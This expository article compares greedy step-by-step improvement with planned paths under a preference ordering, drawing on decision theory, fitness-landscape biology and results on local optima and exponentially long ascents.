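# Greedy step-by-step improvement versus planned paths to preferred states

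## Preferences, available moves and two ways of choosing

In decision theory, a preference ordering ranks states of the world from worse to better. A state is a way the world can be, described as fully as the agent's preferences require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* roughly defines preferring one state to another as considering it more desirable or more choice-worthy. Theorists usually assume that the ordering is complete, meaning that for any two states the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them, and transitive, meaning that an agent who prefers C to A and A to B also prefers C to B.

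A ranking of this kind doesn't include what the agent is able to do. That requires a second relation on the same set of states, which holds between two states when the agent can get from one to the other in a single step, called an available move. The ordering depends on the agent while the moves depend on the world, so there may be no move from the current state to one the agent prefers. A tenant may like a flat by the sea better than her own but have no way to get it except by first giving up her lease and sleeping on a friend's sofa. She will stay in her own flat if she refuses every step that makes things worse, so whether she ever lives by the sea depends on how she chooses among the available moves, as well as on her preferences and the moves themselves.

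### The three-state example

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *a confusion about preference orderings*, reduces the situation to three states and draws the preferences as arrows, each running from the less preferred state to the more preferred one. The agent prefers C to A, and A to B. It starts in A. It can move from A to B and from B to C, but it has no move straight from A to C. (For the tenant, A is the present flat, B the sofa and C the flat by the sea.)

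A greedy agent moves only to states that it strictly prefers to its present one. From A, its only available move leads to B, which is worse, so it stays in A forever, even though it prefers C and could get there in two moves. A planner compares whole sequences of moves. It finds that it can reach C through B, and it makes both moves.

The two agents have the same preferences and the same available moves, and they behave alike in most states. For example, either agent moves immediately from B, the worst of the three states, to C, the best. But a greedy agent that starts in the middle state never improves. Changing the available moves changes the behaviour, even if the preference ordering stays the same.

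| Available moves | Greedy agent starting in A | Planner starting in A |
|---|---|---|
| A to C, A to B, B to C | goes to C | goes to C |
| A to B, B to C | stays in A | goes through B to C |
| A to B | stays in A | stays in A |

If no moves are available from B, the planner has no reason to go there, and an observer could not tell the planner from the greedy agent.

nostalgebraist attaches two conditions to the example. Everything the agent cares about is in the states, so it has no further liking for particular routes or for being in a state at a particular time. Anyone who wants to model such likings must enlarge the set of states, so that "in A, having come through B" counts as a state of its own. The other condition is that the agent does not care so much more about the next step than about the one after it that the spell in B outweighs the arrival in C. A bare ordering cannot settle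 whether that holds, since the answer takes utilities and a rate of discounting.

### The two agents defined

Write x ≻ y for "the agent strictly prefers x to y", and M(x) for the set of states that the agent can reach from x by one available move. Staying put is always possible. The improving moves from x lead to the states in

I(x) = { y ∈ M(x) : y ≻ x }.

A greedy agent in state x moves to some member of I(x), and stops if I(x) is empty. In the example, M(A) contains only B, so I(A) is empty and an agent in A stops. An agent in B could move to C, which is in I(B).

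This definition leaves open which improving move the agent makes when it has several. Steepest ascent is the greedy rule of always taking the best one, meaning a move to a y in I(x) such that no z in I(x) has z ≻ y. Such a y exists if I(x) is finite and not empty. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) states this as a theorem about any finite set of alternatives under a complete and transitive ordering. Steepest ascent doesn't help in A, because A has no improving moves to choose from.

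A planner ranks paths and follows the one it ranks highest. A path is a sequence of states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which x₀ is the present state and each later state xᵢ belongs to M(xᵢ₋₁); the path with n = 0 is to stay put. Unlike the greedy agent, the planner needs a rule that turns a ranking of states into a ranking of paths. The simplest rule ranks paths only by how much the agent prefers their last states. With finitely many states, a planner that uses this rule always arrives at the top, meaning the most preferred state it can reach from its starting point.

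Other rules can give different answers. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post suggests that the agent should care about the state of the world at a particular future time T. Suppose each move takes one unit of time. With T = 1, the planner can only be in A or B at that time, so it stays in A, as the greedy agent does. With T = 2, it can reach C, so it starts moving there. A planner that looks one move ahead and replans after every move follows steepest ascent.

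The greedy rule is right when an agent acts for one step only. According to the textbook chapter *One-Off Decisions*, a rational agent in that situation should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The greedy agent chooses this way at every step, as if each were the last. It also needs much less knowledge than the planner. It has to know its present state, the moves available from there and how the neighbouring states compare with it, while the planner has to know which moves will be available in states it has not yet visited.

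### An arrow as a wish and an arrow as a forecast

The planner's move from A to B goes against an arrow. nostalgebraist wrote the post because people who argue about rational preferences often go from "the agent prefers A to B" to "the agent will never move from A to B" without acknowledging the inference. The inference is valid for a greedy agent but not for a planner, so one has to decide what the arrows mean.

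The arrows can express wishes. An arrow from A to C then means that the agent would pick C if A and C were its only options and nothing came afterwards. Equivalently, the arrows rank destinations for an agent that could jump from any state to any other. Savage explains preference in much the same way. Loosely speaking, he says, a person prefers one act to another if he would choose it when forced to decide between only those two. Someone who reads the arrows as wishes can draw all of them before knowing which moves are available, and need not redraw them when a move becomes unavailable. But the arrows alone no longer determine what the agent will do next. Predicting that also requires knowing the available moves and how the agent chooses.

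The arrows could instead express forecasts, each pointing the way the agent will go. Then, by definition, the agent never moves against an arrow. But we can't draw the arrows until we know which moves are available. In the example, the arrow between A and B has to be reversed because there is no direct move from A to C, and it would turn back if that move became available. If a person thought of a new plan with several stages, we would have to say that she now "prefers" each stage to the one before, although only her idea of how to get what she always wanted has changed. This reading is also circular, because a planner needs preferences in order to plan, and these preferences exist only once the planning is over.

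nostalgebraist thinks the wish reading is the right one if either is, chiefly because it agrees with the standard mathematics of sequential decisions. That mathematics keeps apart a reward function, which scores states whether or not anyone can reach them, a transition function, which records where each action leads, and a policy, which is what the agent does. (A value function, which scores a state by what can be reached from it, comes between them.) The verdict seems correct, and the comparison of the two agents supplies a further reason for it. Under the forecast reading the greedy agent in A prefers A to B and the planner in A prefers B to A. They no longer share an ordering, and it becomes impossible even to state that agents with the same preferences can behave differently.

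The forecast reading resembles the doctrine of revealed preference. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, describes a version of the doctrine in which utility is just a measure of preference, choice reveals preference, and there is no difference between what an agent chooses and what he prefers. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, restates the opposite view, that preferences are comparative judgements a person makes, all things considered. He calls revealed preference theory completely untenable, which other philosophers of economics have disputed. The three-state example does not settle the dispute, but it shows that an observer who sees the planner leave A for B would be wrong to record "prefers B to A", though right to record that the agent chose the plan "go through B to C" over the plan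 "stay". A defender of revealed preference can therefore account for planners, provided that he counts plans, not single moves, as the things chosen.

Two commenters on nostalgebraist's post argued that if the agent can go from A to B and from B to C, then it can go from A to C, and the diagram should include that arrow. This is a valid way to redraw the diagram, and a greedy agent that can treat any sequence of moves as one move does reach C. But whoever combines the moves into sequences has already done the planning, and the redrawn diagram hides the time spent in B. nostalgebraist replied that the agent may discount the future, which would make reaching C through B worth less than reaching it directly, so the two routes should not share an arrow.

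### States or whole histories

A more basic objection is that A, B and C are the wrong things to rank. One participant in the same discussion held that in decision theory an agent takes "only one action, ever", which is to choose a maximal element of its preference ordering. The theory doesn't include time or sequences of actions. To include sequences, one must rank their outcomes, and in the limit entire future histories, and the agent then makes a single choice among those. Another participant applied this to the example, arguing that the agent's real options are to stay in A indefinitely, or to be in B for a little while and then in C. The agent ranks these two histories, and the planner picks the better one, so it never goes against its preferences.

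The same participant pointed out that someone who prefers one condition to another today need not have the same preference tomorrow to be rational. Suppose a man likes to wear green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays, and pays a dollar every Saturday and every Monday to swap. He seems to be wasting money if we look only at the shirts, since he keeps paying to return to one he already had, but he is getting what he wants because his preferences are over histories, meaning which shirt he wears on which days.

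Savage had put the idea into the foundations of the subject. He asks the reader to imagine breaking a sixth egg, possibly rotten, into a bowl that already holds five good ones. If the egg is bad, the person must then decide what to have for breakfast. Savage includes this later decision in the first one by replacing the act "break into bowl" with several longer acts, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast in case of disaster. The person chooses among these once and for all. Savage calls this the "Look before you leap" principle, after the proverb.

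Schwarz's *Aggregating utility across time* takes the outcome of a series of choices to be its whole history, meaning the last stage together with everything that led to it. Adding up the utility of each stage instead can make the ranking depend on the scale's zero point, which decision theorists usually regard as arbitrary. A life of eleven stages worth 1 each beats a life of one stage worth 10, but if we subtract 2 from every stage, the long life scores −11 and the short one 8. If we average the stages, then after six worth 10, adding one miserable stage worth −5 comes out better than adding three tolerable ones worth 3 each. Counting only the final result ignores how it was reached, which a chess player may care about. On Schwarz's account, every decision problem is a one-shot problem in which the agent ranks whole histories by her preferences at the first choice and treats her own later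 choices as she would treat another person's.

nostalgebraist was not persuaded. Some of the best-known arguments in decision theory concern agents who make one choice after another on the basis of lasting preferences. The money pump is the obvious case: a series of trades, each of which the agent wants, that leaves it worse off than when it began. If the theory dealt only with single choices among complete histories, everyone would have dismissed such arguments as a misunderstanding of the subject, and in fact many people take them seriously. Besides, nobody ever faces a choice between two full specifications of the rest of his life. A person who had to make one could only build up a preference between them from what he feels about the events they contain. And if histories are sealed packages with labels on, hardly any ranking of them is irrational, because whatever might make a ranking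 absurd is inside the packages.

The supporters of histories largely agree that choosing an entire future is impractical. The commenter who spoke of a single action called it absurdly so, and considered this a weakness of decision theory. Savage says that deciding now on a policy for one's whole life is "utterly ridiculous", and that planning even a picnic or a game of chess this way is beyond human power. His remedy is to consider only a world small enough that every decision in it can be planned in advance, though he admits that he has no general criteria for picking such worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* starts from this limit and argues that rational decision under uncertainty needs more than the Bayesian theory Savage built wherever some decisions cannot be settled before they arise.

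The rest of the reply is less secure. The commenter with the shirts answered that outcomes can be large sets of histories, such as all those in which he wears a red shirt next Monday and has a thousand dollars, and that most details make no difference to anyone. Choices made at different times then help determine which set comes about, and arguments about sequences of trades still work if the agent's past trades do not alter what it wants. That is a real assumption, but often a mild one for people. The claim that decision theory leaves out time is also too strong, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* is entirely about series of decisions, including those that together serve a person's lasting concerns very badly. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Faria da Costa argues for using different models in different contexts, and says that when someone is deciding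 for herself while time passes, it can be better to model time explicitly than to include it in the consequences.

An ideal planner takes the same path whether it ranks state C above state A and works out a route, or ranks the history "B and then C" above "A throughout", so the choice between the two descriptions matters little. A greedy agent is harder to describe in terms of histories. We would have to say that it picks the best history from a list that never includes "B and then C", and to explain why that history is missing, we would have to refer to single states and the moves between them.

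## Where step-by-step improvement gets stuck

In the three-state example, the greedy agent stops in A because its only available move leads to a worse state. A state with no available move to a better one is a local optimum. The top is always a local optimum, but a greedy agent can also get stuck in one below the top. If the number of states is finite and there are no ties, only these lower local optima can keep a greedy agent from the top.

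### The condition for reaching the top

Suppose there are finitely many states, the agent is never indifferent between two of them, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of moves, whether or not each move is an improvement. Because of the last assumption, the best state the agent can reach (the top) is the same wherever it starts. Then a greedy agent reaches the top from every start if and only if every other state has an available move to a better one.

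For the "if" part, every move takes a greedy agent to a state it strictly prefers, so by transitivity it never returns to a state it has left. Since there are finitely many states, it must stop somewhere, and it stops only at a state with no improving move. The top is the only such state. For the "only if" part, suppose some state short of the top has no improving move. An agent that starts there stays there.

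The proof works whichever improving move the agent picks, so the result covers steepest ascent, a random choice among the improving moves, and always taking the smallest improvement. An agent can get stuck even when a path to the best state exists. If we add moves from C to B and from B to A in the three-state example, the agent can get from any state to any other, but it still stays in A. With infinitely many states, an agent can also keep improving without ever reaching the best one. For example, an agent that can only step along a row of states worth 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reaches a state worth 1.

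When there is a local optimum below the best state, where step-by-step improvement ends depends on where it starts. Suppose a woman ranks four jobs, from worst to best, as shop assistant, apprentice electrician, warehouse supervisor and electrician. A shop assistant can become an apprentice or a supervisor, and an apprentice can qualify as an electrician. A supervisor or an electrician can only go back to being a shop assistant.

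- If she starts as an apprentice, every improving path reaches the top.
- If she starts in the shop, some improving paths do. Steepest ascent makes her a supervisor, because that is the best job on offer at the moment, and there she stops. Had she taken the smaller improvement, she would have become an electrician.
- If she starts as a supervisor, no improving path does, and she needs a detour.

For a single agent without ties, the mixed case can only occur if there is a local optimum below the top. If every start had at least one improving path to the top, no such optimum could exist, and all improving paths would reach the top. With several agents, every start can have an improving path to the top even if some improving paths never get there. Game theorists call the weaker condition, that every start has at least one such path, weak acyclicity.

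Biologists worked out much of the theory of local optima. For them, a state is a genotype, a move is a mutation at one site, and genotypes are ranked by fitness. They call this a fitness landscape and its local optima peaks. Harmful mutations rarely spread through a large population, so natural selection moves the population uphill much as a greedy agent would move, although nobody chooses the steps. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) defines two kinds of basin around a peak. The adaptive basin contains every genotype from which some improving path leads to the peak, and the gradient basin contains every genotype from which steepest ascent leads there. Only adaptive basins can overlap. The shop assistant is in the adaptive basins of both good jobs, but only in the gradient basin of the supervisor's job.

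### Plateaus and concave objectives

A greedy agent can also get stuck because of ties. Suppose the agent in A can also move to a state D, which it likes exactly as much as A, and from D to C. It could then reach C without ever being worse off, but it still stays in A because D is no improvement. Connected states that are tied with one another form a plateau.

The obvious remedy is to accept sideways moves as well. According to *Cover-Encodings of Fitness Landscapes*, a random walk that accepts equal or better neighbours eventually finds a global optimum if the landscape has no strict local optimum. This condition has to cover plateaus as well as single states, because two tied states whose other neighbours are all worse also trap the walk. Randomness matters too, because an agent with a fixed rule might go back and forth between A and D forever. In the simulations of *On the incongruence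 of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes*, a steepest-ascent walk that reaches a plateau moves to tied neighbours at random, without undoing its mutations, until it finds a better one. Many of those plateaus existed only because the measurements were too noisy to tell similar genotypes apart.

Some objectives have no local optimum short of the top. Let the states be points in a continuous space with no gaps or dents (a convex set), and let the utility function f be concave, which means that its graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points. Suppose y is better than x. For any t between 0 and 1,

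f((1 − t)x + ty) ≥ (1 − t)f(x) + t f(y) > f(x).

So every point on the line from x to y, however close to x, is better than x. An agent that can take a small step in any direction always has an improving move until it reaches the top.

A greedy agent can get stuck even on a concave function if it can't step in every direction. Consider f(x, y) = x + y − 3|x − y| on the square where x and y each run from 0 to 1. This function is concave and reaches its maximum at the corner (1, 1). At (½, ½) its value is 1. Raising x alone by t changes the value to 1 − 2t, and lowering x alone by t changes it to 1 − 4t. The same is true of y. An agent that changes one coordinate at a time is therefore stuck at (½, ½), although raising both together would take it straight to the maximum.

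### What changes when the moves change

Whether a state is a local optimum depends only on how it compares with its neighbours. If B is worth 0 and A is worth 1, the greedy agent stays in A whether C is worth 2 or a million. Nowak and Krug (2015), in *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, point out that three kinds of uphill walk depend only on how the states rank: steepest ascent, a random choice among better neighbours, and a "reluctant" walk that always takes the smallest improvement. The size of the gains matters for a walk that takes each improving step with a probability proportional to its gain, but it doesn't affect where that walk can get stuck.

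Whether a state is a local optimum depends on the available moves as well as the preference order. Removing a move can create a local optimum. Adding a move can eliminate one, as a move from A to C would in the three-state example, but can never create one, because it only gives some state one more neighbour.

But a greedy agent can do worse when it has more moves to choose from. If the warehouse had no vacancy for a shop assistant, the woman would take the apprenticeship and end up as an electrician. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar result in simulated landscapes, where increasing the number of possible variants at each site gave every genotype more neighbours. This created more improving paths to the highest peak but lowered the probability of reaching it, because more of the improving paths led elsewhere.

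Removing states also removes the moves through them. In *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA*, Huang, Zhou and Li (2025) tested their landscape-analysis software on a simulated landscape with some genotypes left out. When half were missing, a measure of access to the highest peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.67 to 0.32, although the ranking of the remaining genotypes had not changed.

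### Counting local optima in a random ordering

We can use what biologists call the House of Cards model to work out how common local optima are when nothing has been arranged to help or hinder the agent. In this model, a state consists of n yes/no features, so there are 2ⁿ states, and each move changes one feature. All the states are ranked at random.

A state has n neighbours, and it is a local optimum if it is the best of the n + 1 states in this group. Each of them is equally likely to be the best, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). Expected numbers add up even when the events are not independent, so the expected number of local optima is

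2ⁿ/(n + 1).

For n = 10, this is about 93 of 1,024 states, and for n = 20, about 49,900 of 1,048,576. Individual random orderings stay close to these averages. The standard deviation is about 6 for n = 10 and about 150 for n = 20, according to a variance formula in Pahujani and Krug (2025), *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*.

If the agent can change one or two of the ten features at once, each state has 10 + 45 = 55 neighbours, and by the same calculation the expected number of local optima drops from 93 to 1,024/56, or about 18. If it can change any number of features at once, the only local optimum is the best state overall.

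### Do many dimensions rescue greedy search?

A greedy agent gets stuck when it reaches a local optimum, a state that is better than all of its neighbours. States with more features have more neighbours, so each state is less likely to be a local optimum, which suggests that a greedy agent should do well. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher argued this way about evolution. Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, thought that a population would usually get stuck because a landscape has so many peaks. Pahujani and Krug observe that the random ordering supports both views. As n grows, the share of states that are local optima, 1/(n + 1), goes to zero, while their number, 2ⁿ/(n + 1), goes to infinity.

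Fisher's point concerns a state picked at random, whereas a greedy agent keeps climbing until no neighbouring state is better. In a random ordering, this happens quickly. Nowak and Krug give the average length of the climb for large n. A walk that picks any better neighbour at random takes about ln n steps, which is about 3 for n = 20. Steepest ascent takes e − 1 ≈ 1.72 steps however large n is, because the best of many neighbours already ranks so high that few states are better. The reluctant walk takes about n/2 steps in simulations.

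A random starting state differs from the top state in half its features on average. With twenty features, steepest ascent would need about ten steps to reach the top, but it stops after one or two, so it almost never gets there.

Many dimensions do help the agent reach a good state. Nowak and Krug calculate the share of states that rank above the one where each walk ends. For large n, this share is approximately 0.40/n for steepest ascent, 0.62/n for the random uphill walk and 1/n for the reluctant walk. For n = 20, steepest ascent therefore ends in roughly the best 2% of states, but the agent would still prefer some 20,000 others. As features are added, this number grows, although the share shrinks. How much the agent loses by stopping there depends on its utilities, which the ordering doesn't determine.

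An agent that stops short of the top may have missed an improving path that leads there. Pahujani and Krug calculate the expected number of direct improving paths, which change each feature that differs between the start and the target exactly once. If d features differ, the agent can change them one at a time in d! different orders. An order gives an improving path if all d − 1 states on the way rank between the start and the target, and if they come in ascending order. The first condition has probability β^(d−1), where β is the share of all states that rank between the start and the target, and the second then has probability 1/(d − 1)!. The expected number of direct improving paths is therefore d·β^(d−1). If the target is the top, ten features away, and the start is in the middle of the ranking, this is about 0.02.

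There are many more indirect paths, on which the agent changes a feature and later changes it back. Srivastava and colleagues report that when there are many sites with four possible variants each, about 53% of all genotypes have an improving path to an average peak of a random landscape. So the random ordering mostly belongs to the mixed case. Improving paths to the top are common, but an agent that cannot see ahead is unlikely to take one.

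### How interaction between features produces local optima

A random ordering is an extreme assumption, because it makes neighbouring states no closer in rank than distant ones. At the opposite extreme, each feature contributes to utility independently of the others, so the agent can set the features one by one, in any order, and every improving path reaches the best state. Cases between these extremes require some interaction among the features.

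A family lives in the city without a car. It would most like to live in the country with a car, but moving without buying a car, or buying a car without moving, would leave it worse off than it is now. Biologists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. Epistasis is any interaction between mutations, and here each change turns the other from harmful to beneficial. If these are the only two features, the family is at a local optimum.

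With yes/no features and no ties, a second local optimum requires a pair of features with reciprocal sign epistasis. Suppose there are two local optima. We fix as many features as we can while the remaining states still have two local optima, and call these x and y. They differ in every feature that can still vary, since otherwise we could fix one more. Let z be the best of the other remaining states. It shares at least one varying feature with x. If we fix that feature too, y is excluded and x is the only local optimum left, so z has a better neighbour. Only x and y can be better than z, so that neighbour is x. By the same reasoning, y is a neighbour of z. Therefore x and y differ in just two features, and each is better than the two states between them, which is reciprocal sign epistasis.

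Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, state the result in its general form. A landscape has no reciprocal sign epistasis if and only if it has a single local optimum no matter which features are fixed, or at what values. A greedy agent on such a landscape always reaches the optimum, and a short improving path exists from every starting point, though some rules for choosing moves can take exponentially long.

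Reciprocal sign epistasis does not guarantee a second local optimum. Suppose the family can also change a third feature, where it works. It would like to work from home, and without a commute it would prefer the country even without a car. It can now start working from home, then move, then buy the car, and each step is an improvement. Srivastava and colleagues report that a landscape with m peaks must contain at least m − 1 cases of reciprocal sign epistasis, yet a landscape with many features can have a single peak even if almost every pair of features shows this epistasis in almost every setting of the rest.

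Stuart Kauffman and Edward Weinberger's NK model makes the amount of interaction adjustable. A state has N features. Each feature contributes an amount that depends on its own setting and on the settings of K others, and the model draws a random number for every combination of those K + 1 settings. Fitness is the sum of the contributions. With K = 0 the features are independent, and there is one local optimum. With K = N − 1 every contribution depends on everything, and the ordering is completely random. (Nowak and Krug count the feature itself, so their K is larger by one.)

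The easiest version to calculate divides the features into separate blocks, with interaction only inside a block. A state is then a local optimum exactly when each of its blocks is at a local optimum of its own. Each block of b features has 2^b/(b + 1) on average, and multiplying across the blocks gives the total. For twenty features:

| Features in each block | K | Expected local optima among 1,048,576 states |
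|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | about 18 |
| 4 | 3 | about 336 |
| 5 | 4 | about 809 |
| 10 | 9 | about 8,670 |
| 20 | 19 | about 49,900 |

The number of local optima grows exponentially with N even when each feature has only one partner. This growth also occurs without blocks. Nowak and Krug cite a rigorous result for the version in which each feature interacts with the next one. With one common distribution for the random numbers, each added feature multiplies the number of local optima by about 1.13.

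Fewer local optima do not necessarily make the top easier to reach. When features interact only in blocks of two, each block has four states. If these are ranked at random, the two best differ in both features with probability 1/3, which makes both of them local optima. The agent starts at the lower one with probability 1/4. The chance that it can't reach a block's best setting by improving moves is therefore 1/12, and changing features in other blocks doesn't help because the blocks do not interact. With N features, an improving path to the top exists from a random start with probability (11/12)^(N/2), which is about 42% for twenty features and about 1% for a hundred. Srivastava and colleagues describe the same effect in NK models generally. If K stays fixed while N grows, improving paths between distant states disappear almost entirely, and the landscape becomes less accessible than a random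 one with far more peaks.

The number of local optima also depends on which features interact. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) measures interaction by comparing the effect of a change before and after another feature has changed. The correlation between the two effects is 1 if features are independent and 0 in a random ordering. In a broad class of landscapes where all features behave alike, this correlation and the number of features determine the expected number of local optima. Grouping the interactions into blocks raises that number slightly. If only a small subset of the features interact, the number falls sharply, even when the average amount of interaction is the same.

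### Measured landscapes

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured one of the largest landscapes so far. They edited nine DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that encodes an enzyme blocked by the antibiotic trimethoprim. Four possible letters at each site give 262,144 genotypes. The team grew the mutants together with the antibiotic, in six parallel cultures, and sequenced their DNA before and after to see which had become more common. They obtained fitness values for 261,382 genotypes. In 93% of these, the enzyme did not work. The team removed the non-working genotypes that had only non-working neighbours, then analysed the largest connected part of the remainder, which has 135,178 genotypes.

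The fitness landscape contains 514 peaks, and 408 of them are less fit than the ordinary bacterium. The researchers classed 74 as high. They then simulated a million uphill walks from random starting points, and 76.5% ended on a high peak, after an average of 5.6 steps. If all peaks were equally likely end points, the figure would be 14%. Each high peak can be reached by improving steps from a very large set of genotypes, and these sets largely overlap, with 47.5% of genotypes able to reach all 74. A typical low peak can be reached from only 28 genotypes. The reciprocal kind of interaction also occurs in only 12.5% of pairs, compared with a third in a random ordering.

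This is good evidence that a greedy process can do well on a landscape with hundreds of local optima. It is weaker evidence that such a process can reach the top, because a walk counted as successful if it ended on any of the 74 high peaks. Which peak it reached depended largely on chance. Walks from the same starting genotype ended on about thirty different high peaks on average, and only 36% of those walks ended on the most common one.

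Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, asked whether the result was typical. They reproduced it almost exactly, at 76.4%. When they used all 261,382 measured genotypes, the number of peaks rose to 4,055, and 69.1% of walks reached the highest 14%. They ran the same test on five other measured landscapes. Across all six, the share of walks that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4%, for a fluorescent protein, to 96.9%. In random landscapes it was about 25%, which is still more than the 14% expected if walks were equally likely to end at any peak.

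Li and Zhang also showed that the landscape was much smoother than it had seemed. Papkou and colleagues had said that it had about as many peaks as a completely random one, which made their finding look more surprising. The landscape has 514 peaks, but randomly shuffling its fitness values gave 5,913 on average, and shuffling only those of the working genotypes gave 1,487. Li and Zhang then compared it with artificial landscapes that had a similar share of peaks, made by adding random values to a steady slope towards one best genotype. Walks on these landscapes reached high peaks at least as often. *Greedy adaptive walks on a correlated fitness landscape* had studied steepest ascent on this kind of landscape in 2015, treating the random ordering and the fully additive landscape as its two limits. Li and Zhang conclude that the high success rate is unsurprising for a landscape of this size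 and with this share of peaks.

In a harder case, from *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*, 10,000 simulated walks started from among the least fit 5% of genotypes of an RNA molecule. None reached the maximum within ten steps, and only 6% came within 5% of it. The median walk still ended just 8% below the maximum, so here too a walk can do well without reaching the top.

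A real population sometimes seems to have crossed a fitness landscape where no path improves at every step. Pahujani and Krug discuss a study of the fifteen mutations that separate the spike protein of the original SARS-CoV-2 virus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. The mutations can occur in 15! orders, more than a trillion, and none of these orders strengthens the protein's binding to the human receptor at every step. The investigators concluded that Omicron had spread by evading immunity, so receptor binding was the wrong measure of fitness. Similarly, an observer who sees an agent move to a state that seems worse has to consider that he may have ranked the states wrongly.

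The six landscapes in Li and Zhang's comparison each have between four and fifteen variable sites, while real genomes have vastly more. Measurement error probably makes these landscapes look more rugged than they are, because noise creates false peaks. Fisher's argument may also be stronger in larger landscapes because genotypes can tie in fitness, which the random ordering doesn't allow. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations in which very many genotypes produced the same RNA structure or other trait, and so had the same fitness. Although the researchers assigned fitness to the traits at random, these large plateaus made the best trait more accessible, because a population can drift across a plateau until it reaches a genotype that a further mutation can improve.

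## How long the climb can take

A greedy agent that never gets stuck can still take too long. It never returns to a state it has left, so with n yes/no features it makes at most 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For n = 50 this limit is about a quadrillion moves, which would take about 36 million years at one move a second. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, treat this slowness as a second way for step-by-step improvement to fail, less well known than stopping at a poor local optimum. It can happen even when the only local optimum is the global one.

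### A path through every state

Victor Klee and George Minty built the classic example in the early 1970s while studying the simplex method, which solves linear optimisation problems by moving from corner to corner of a region and improving the objective as it goes. A small version needs only three features, each shown below as a digit, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Each move changes one digit.

| Move | State | Utility | Change |
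|---|---|---|---|
| start | 000 | 0 | |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | third feature on |
| 2 | 011 | 2 | second on |
| 3 | 010 | 3 | third off |
| 4 | 110 | 4 | first on |
| 5 | 111 | 5 | third on |
| 6 | 101 | 6 | second off |
| 7 | 100 | 7 | third off |

The path visits all eight states. From every state except 100, moving to the next state in the table is an improvement, so 100 is the only local optimum.

Until move 4 the first feature is off, and the last two digits run through 00, 01, 11, 10. After move 4 they run through the same list backwards. The general method, described in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues, 2026), is to take a landscape with a long path, make a reversed copy, and add a feature that switches from the original to the copy. If the old path has L moves, the new one has 2L + 1, with L moves in the original,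 one for the switch, and L in the copy. Starting from a single feature, the lengths are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 for n features.

An agent follows this path if it always takes the smallest improvement. Steepest ascent goes from 000 to 100 in one move. From any other start, it corrects the first wrong digit at each move, so it never needs more than n moves. The Klee-Minty landscape is therefore slow to climb only under some rules, and slowing steepest ascent requires a different construction.

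### Short paths that steepest ascent misses

Semismooth landscapes, such as the Klee-Minty landscape, are those without reciprocal sign epistasis. They have a single local optimum whichever features we fix. On any semismooth landscape, an agent can reach the top by changing each wrong feature exactly once. If we fix the features that already agree with the top, the top is still the only local optimum among the remaining states, so the agent can improve by changing one of the wrong features. The same argument then applies to the new state, and so on until the agent reaches the top. The greedy agent can't choose its moves this way because it doesn't know which features agree with the top.

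Cohen, Cooper and colleagues (2020), in *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems*, describe "winding" landscapes on which steepest ascent takes a very long way round. Here is its path on a winding landscape with four features:

| Move | State | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0000 | 0 |
| 1 | 1000 | 2 |
| 2 | 1100 | 4 |
| 3 | 1110 | 7 |
| 4 | 1111 | 10 |
| 5 | 0111 | 12 |
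| 6 | 0011 | 14 |

The agent could have reached the top in two moves, through 0010. But at the start, turning on the third feature raises utility by only 1, while turning on the first raises it by 2. The agent therefore turns on the first two features, then the last two, and then has to turn the first two off.

A larger winding landscape adds two features to the old one. Turning either on brings only a small gain until the agent has reached the top of the old landscape. The agent then turns on both, which reverses the old landscape, so it has to climb that landscape again. If the old climb took T moves, the new one takes 2T + 2. With 2k features, the climb takes 2^(k+1) − 2 moves. For forty features, that is 2,097,150 moves, although two would have been enough.

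If we turn the small gains into small losses, the short path is no longer improving. The agent then has only one improving move at each step, so every greedy rule follows the long path.

### How little interaction is needed

Cohen and colleagues prove that in the winding landscapes, the number of interacting pairs of features must grow with the square of the number of features. Greedy search might be quick when each feature interacts with only a few others.

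Researchers study this by writing utility as a sum of contributions from single features and small groups of features. They draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that contribute jointly. In 1988 Armin Haken and Michael Luby published a landscape with 7n features, arranged as a chain of small groups, on which steepest ascent can take at least 2ⁿ moves. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez's *Greed is slow on sparse graphs of oriented valued constraints* (2025) describes a simpler one with 6n features. No feature interacts with more than three others, and there is only one local optimum, but steepest ascent takes 7(2ⁿ − 1) moves to find it. That is 7,161 moves for 60 features and more than seven trillion for 240.

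These landscapes are slow for steepest ascent but quick for many other rules. Kaznatcheev and Volgering built a sparse landscape that is slow for every greedy rule. It has 8m features in a chain of m groups, and from one start the agent never has more than one improving move. The agent makes four moves in the first group, which set off a complete climb through the rest of the chain. Four more moves in the first group set off a climb back, and two moves finish the path. Each added group therefore doubles the length of the climb and adds ten moves, for a total of 10(2ᵐ − 1).

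The graph in the 2026 paper by Cohen and colleagues looks like a windmill, with 2n triangles sharing one central feature. One improving path on this landscape has 10·2ⁿ − 9 moves. From the same start, steepest ascent changes the central feature and reaches a local optimum in a single move. Cohen and colleagues also prove that every start on a landscape of this kind has some improving path with fewer than three moves per feature.

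### Finding any local optimum by any method

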